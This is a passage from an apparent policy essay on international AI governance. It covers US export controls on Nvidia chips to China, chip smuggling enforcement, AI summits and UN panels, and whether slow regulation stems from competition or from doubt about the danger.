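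Congress is close to going further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the third would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The defence bill had not yet passed. The Business Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI support all three measures.

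Export controls can help restrain AI by keeping China short of chips. Gan's model of a pause implies that this shortage would give inspectors more time to catch a secret race. It would also lengthen the American lead and, by Amodei's reasoning, leave more time for slowing down.

Export controls on chips make an agreement harder to reach if they are unconditional. In Barrett's treaty model, trade restrictions persuade countries to join because members are exempt. If China loses access to the chips whether or not it limits its AI development, the controls give it no reason to limit it. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, but the chips would then speed up China's AI development, and Congress shows no sign of wanting such a bargain.

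China is also developing its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent attributes China's small orders for the H200 to this effort, though he thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind. Chinese chips would not carry American tracking devices, so an agreement based on counting chips would depend more on inspectors. Tracking exports would not help China check American data centres either.

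Even physical goods are hard to control. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of smuggling chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, amid a public scandal.

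### Summits and the United Nations

Other governments have mostly produced declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced the company commitments described earlier. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The summits led to a regular international scientific report and encouraged several countries to found institutes that test models, but they created no obligations that a government could enforce.

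The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only civilian uses, and neither can impose binding rules. Chatham House argues that no international institution has made substantial progress on governing AI, and that the UN's need for consensus tends to weaken its agreements. This matches the finding that treaties negotiated in larger forums tend to achieve less. A panel can still be useful if governments disagree about the facts, because they may trust its findings more than those of an American company.

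### Competition or honest disagreement

One explanation for the slow progress is that each government fears losing ground to others. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump justified his order against state AI laws partly by the need to keep pace with China. Chatham House says that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It also says that Britain's government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment.

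The other explanation is that many politicians do not believe the danger is great or near. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need watching. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Both face the same competition from China, so competition alone cannot explain why they disagree.

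An essay in Just Security, written while the AI Act was still a draft, gave two reasons why there was no ban. The threat did not seem immediate, and a ban might push research elsewhere. The essay also described a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge identified half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear. Governments can therefore delay for a long time even if they are neither reckless nor in a race.

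Requiring companies to report accidents barely slows them down, so a government worried only about competition should have little objection to it. The lack of such a requirement in US federal law therefore suggests that doubt about the danger, industry lobbying or slow legislative procedure also matters. California is home to several leading developers and had the most to lose if they left, yet it passed a frontier AI law. Its law and the EU's apply to companies based elsewhere that do business there, so a company can't avoid them by moving its headquarters. A large market therefore has less reason than a small country to fear that regulation will drive companies away.

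Politicians' statements about their motives are weak evidence, for the same reason that executives' essays are. A government can blame China for its inaction when it really doubts the danger, or say that the science is unsettled when it really wants to win the race. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

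Chatham House and Just Security both suggest that serious international rules may come only after a crisis. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of that idea. Within five months it had led to a bill in Congress and helped prompt Amodei's call for a slower pace, but it had not led to a new federal law. Nobody is known to have died in the attack, and it may have been too mild to change many minds about the danger.
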